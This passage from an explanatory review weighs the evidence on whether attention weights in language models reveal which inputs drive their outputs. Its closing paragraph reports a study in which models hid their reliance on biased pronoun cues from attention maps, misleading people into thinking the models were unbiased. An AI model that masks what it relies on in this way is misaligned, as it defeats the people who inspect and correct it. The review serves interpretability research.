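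Jain and Wallace showed that many of these networks' predictions don't depend on one particular set of attention weights, which counts against the claim that attention caused those predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the learned weights are not arbitrary and carry useful information about the task. Both findings can be true, and neither changes the low correlations between attention weights and the effects of removing inputs. Those correlations remain the most direct evidence about how these networks make predictions.

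The result also depends on the task. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that altering attention had little effect when a model classified a single text. In translation and in tasks that compare two texts, altering attention significantly reduced performance, and attention correlated with importance scores.

### Changing attention in language models

Language models need learned attention far more than the news classifiers did. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) trained 500-million-parameter models with simplified forms of attention. A model that used one of these forms throughout had a perplexity of 79.9 on Wikipedia text, compared with 38.1 for a model with standard attention.

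Large attention weights also tend to fall on tokens that matter to the output. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) tested nine language models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. At every head, layer and query, they kept the N tokens with the largest weights and set the other weights to zero. This raised prediction error much less than keeping N random tokens did.

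Part of that advantage probably arises because the remaining weights weren't renormalised, so keeping a few random tokens shrinks each head's output towards zero. In a separate test, the model often needed substantially fewer tokens when the weights were renormalised. The experiment is still good evidence that the largest weights cause much of what attention contributes, but it doesn't rank the input words, because each head and layer kept its own set of tokens.

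Mudarisov and colleagues also placed the same supporting fact in increasing amounts of irrelevant text. As the text grew to about 4,000 tokens, the fact's tokens received less attention and ranked lower, although the answer still depended on the fact. A low attention weight in a long document may therefore reflect the number of competing tokens rather than low importance.

Other researchers increase attention to chosen parts of a prompt. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several such methods and reports that they make models follow instructions better. PASTA reduces attention to everything except the instruction in selected heads. SpotLight, from *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025), raises attention to the instruction in all heads, but only when it receives less than a target share. If raising attention to an instruction changes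 a model's output, then attention to it can affect the output, but this doesn't show that the original weights ranked the parts of the prompt by importance.

Giving tokens more attention does not always help a model. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation in four models by adding a constant to their match scores. They found no significant improvement in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, losses at longer distances offset small gains at short distances. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from only two runs. They conclude that these tokens contribute through the information in their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive.

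The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The largest constant, 2, multiplies a token's weight relative to unaffected tokens by e², or about 7.4, but Dangal and Shakya measured an increase of only 16% to 24%. An increase that small would make sense if these tokens already had about 80% of the attention. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, but most of the distances they tested were longer. And a model may already get all the useful information from a comma, so finding no benefit from more attention doesn't show that the existing attention is unnecessary.

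Value vectors may explain why some of these interventions work and others don't. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), as in the one-head formulas, a token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and its value vector. Increasing the weight therefore amplifies whatever the value vector contributes, which may be useful for an instruction but not for a comma.

### Whether the most attention means the most effect

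The layers that attend most to an item can have almost no effect on the output. In *Progressive Cramming* (2026), Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues optimised a single input vector until a frozen language model could reproduce a whole text from it. Placing this vector before the original text reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 61.9% to 40.8%. The vector also became an attention sink, receiving 20% to 60% of the attention in some layers.

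They then stopped the model from attending to the vector in one layer at a time. Accuracy barely changed when they did this in the later layers where the vector received the most attention. They also blocked groups of layers, since single-layer tests can miss redundancy between layers. Blocking only the first several layers restored normal accuracy, while blocking from the last layer backwards didn't help until they reached the early ones. Two smaller models behaved similarly. The vector was an artificial input, so ordinary words may behave differently, but the experiment shows that averaging attention over layers can give the most influence to layers that hardly matter.

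Similarly, an attention head may contribute little to a model's predictions even if its attention matches known biology. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranked 324 heads in a model of gene activity by how well their attention matched known relationships between genes. Removing the best-matching heads did less harm than removing random ones, and making attention uniform in the top ten left the model's test score almost unchanged. All the effects were small, though. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score only from about 0.704 to 0.697.

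Such experiments can themselves mislead if the code has errors or the measure of the output is too coarse. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* argues that researchers also need to compare the ablated head with matched controls, on data they did not use to select it.

The choice of importance score matters even more for models that reason in writing. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to mathematics problems by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. To measure a sentence's importance, they had the model write 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it. From the second set, they kept only those in which a sentence with a different meaning took its place, then compared the results with the first set. They also selected 16 heads whose attention concentrated on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more attention from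 these heads tended to have larger effects on later sentences, with an average rank correlation of 0.22.

Agreement of 0.22 is low, but two intervention methods agreed with each other about as poorly. When Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the change in each later sentence, the results had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with those from rewriting. The correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention measures direct effects, while rewriting also includes indirect effects through the text the model writes afterwards. Because the methods measure different effects and the random continuations add noise, 0.22 is weak evidence against attention.

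The researchers chose the 16 heads for how concentrated their attention was, not for how well it matched the importance scores, so this choice is unlikely to have inflated the agreement. Position could still have affected both measures. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, which is evidence that the heads matter but doesn't show that each highlighted sentence matters.

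### Whether attention explains an output to a person

Studies with people mostly test plausibility. Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues asked people, for 200 examples, whether the three words with the most attention were relevant to a model's prediction. The judges agreed closely with one another, and their kappa was above 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This shows that people can judge such explanations consistently, but not that the model used the words.

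A model can rely on words that receive little attention. In an experiment that Bibal and colleagues summarise, Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models on gender-biased data, where words such as pronouns strongly predicted the answer, and penalised the models for attending to those words. The models continued to use them, but the words no longer stood out in the attention maps, which misled people into thinking the models were unbiased. Removing or swapping the pronouns and measuring the change in the predictions would have revealed the bias.
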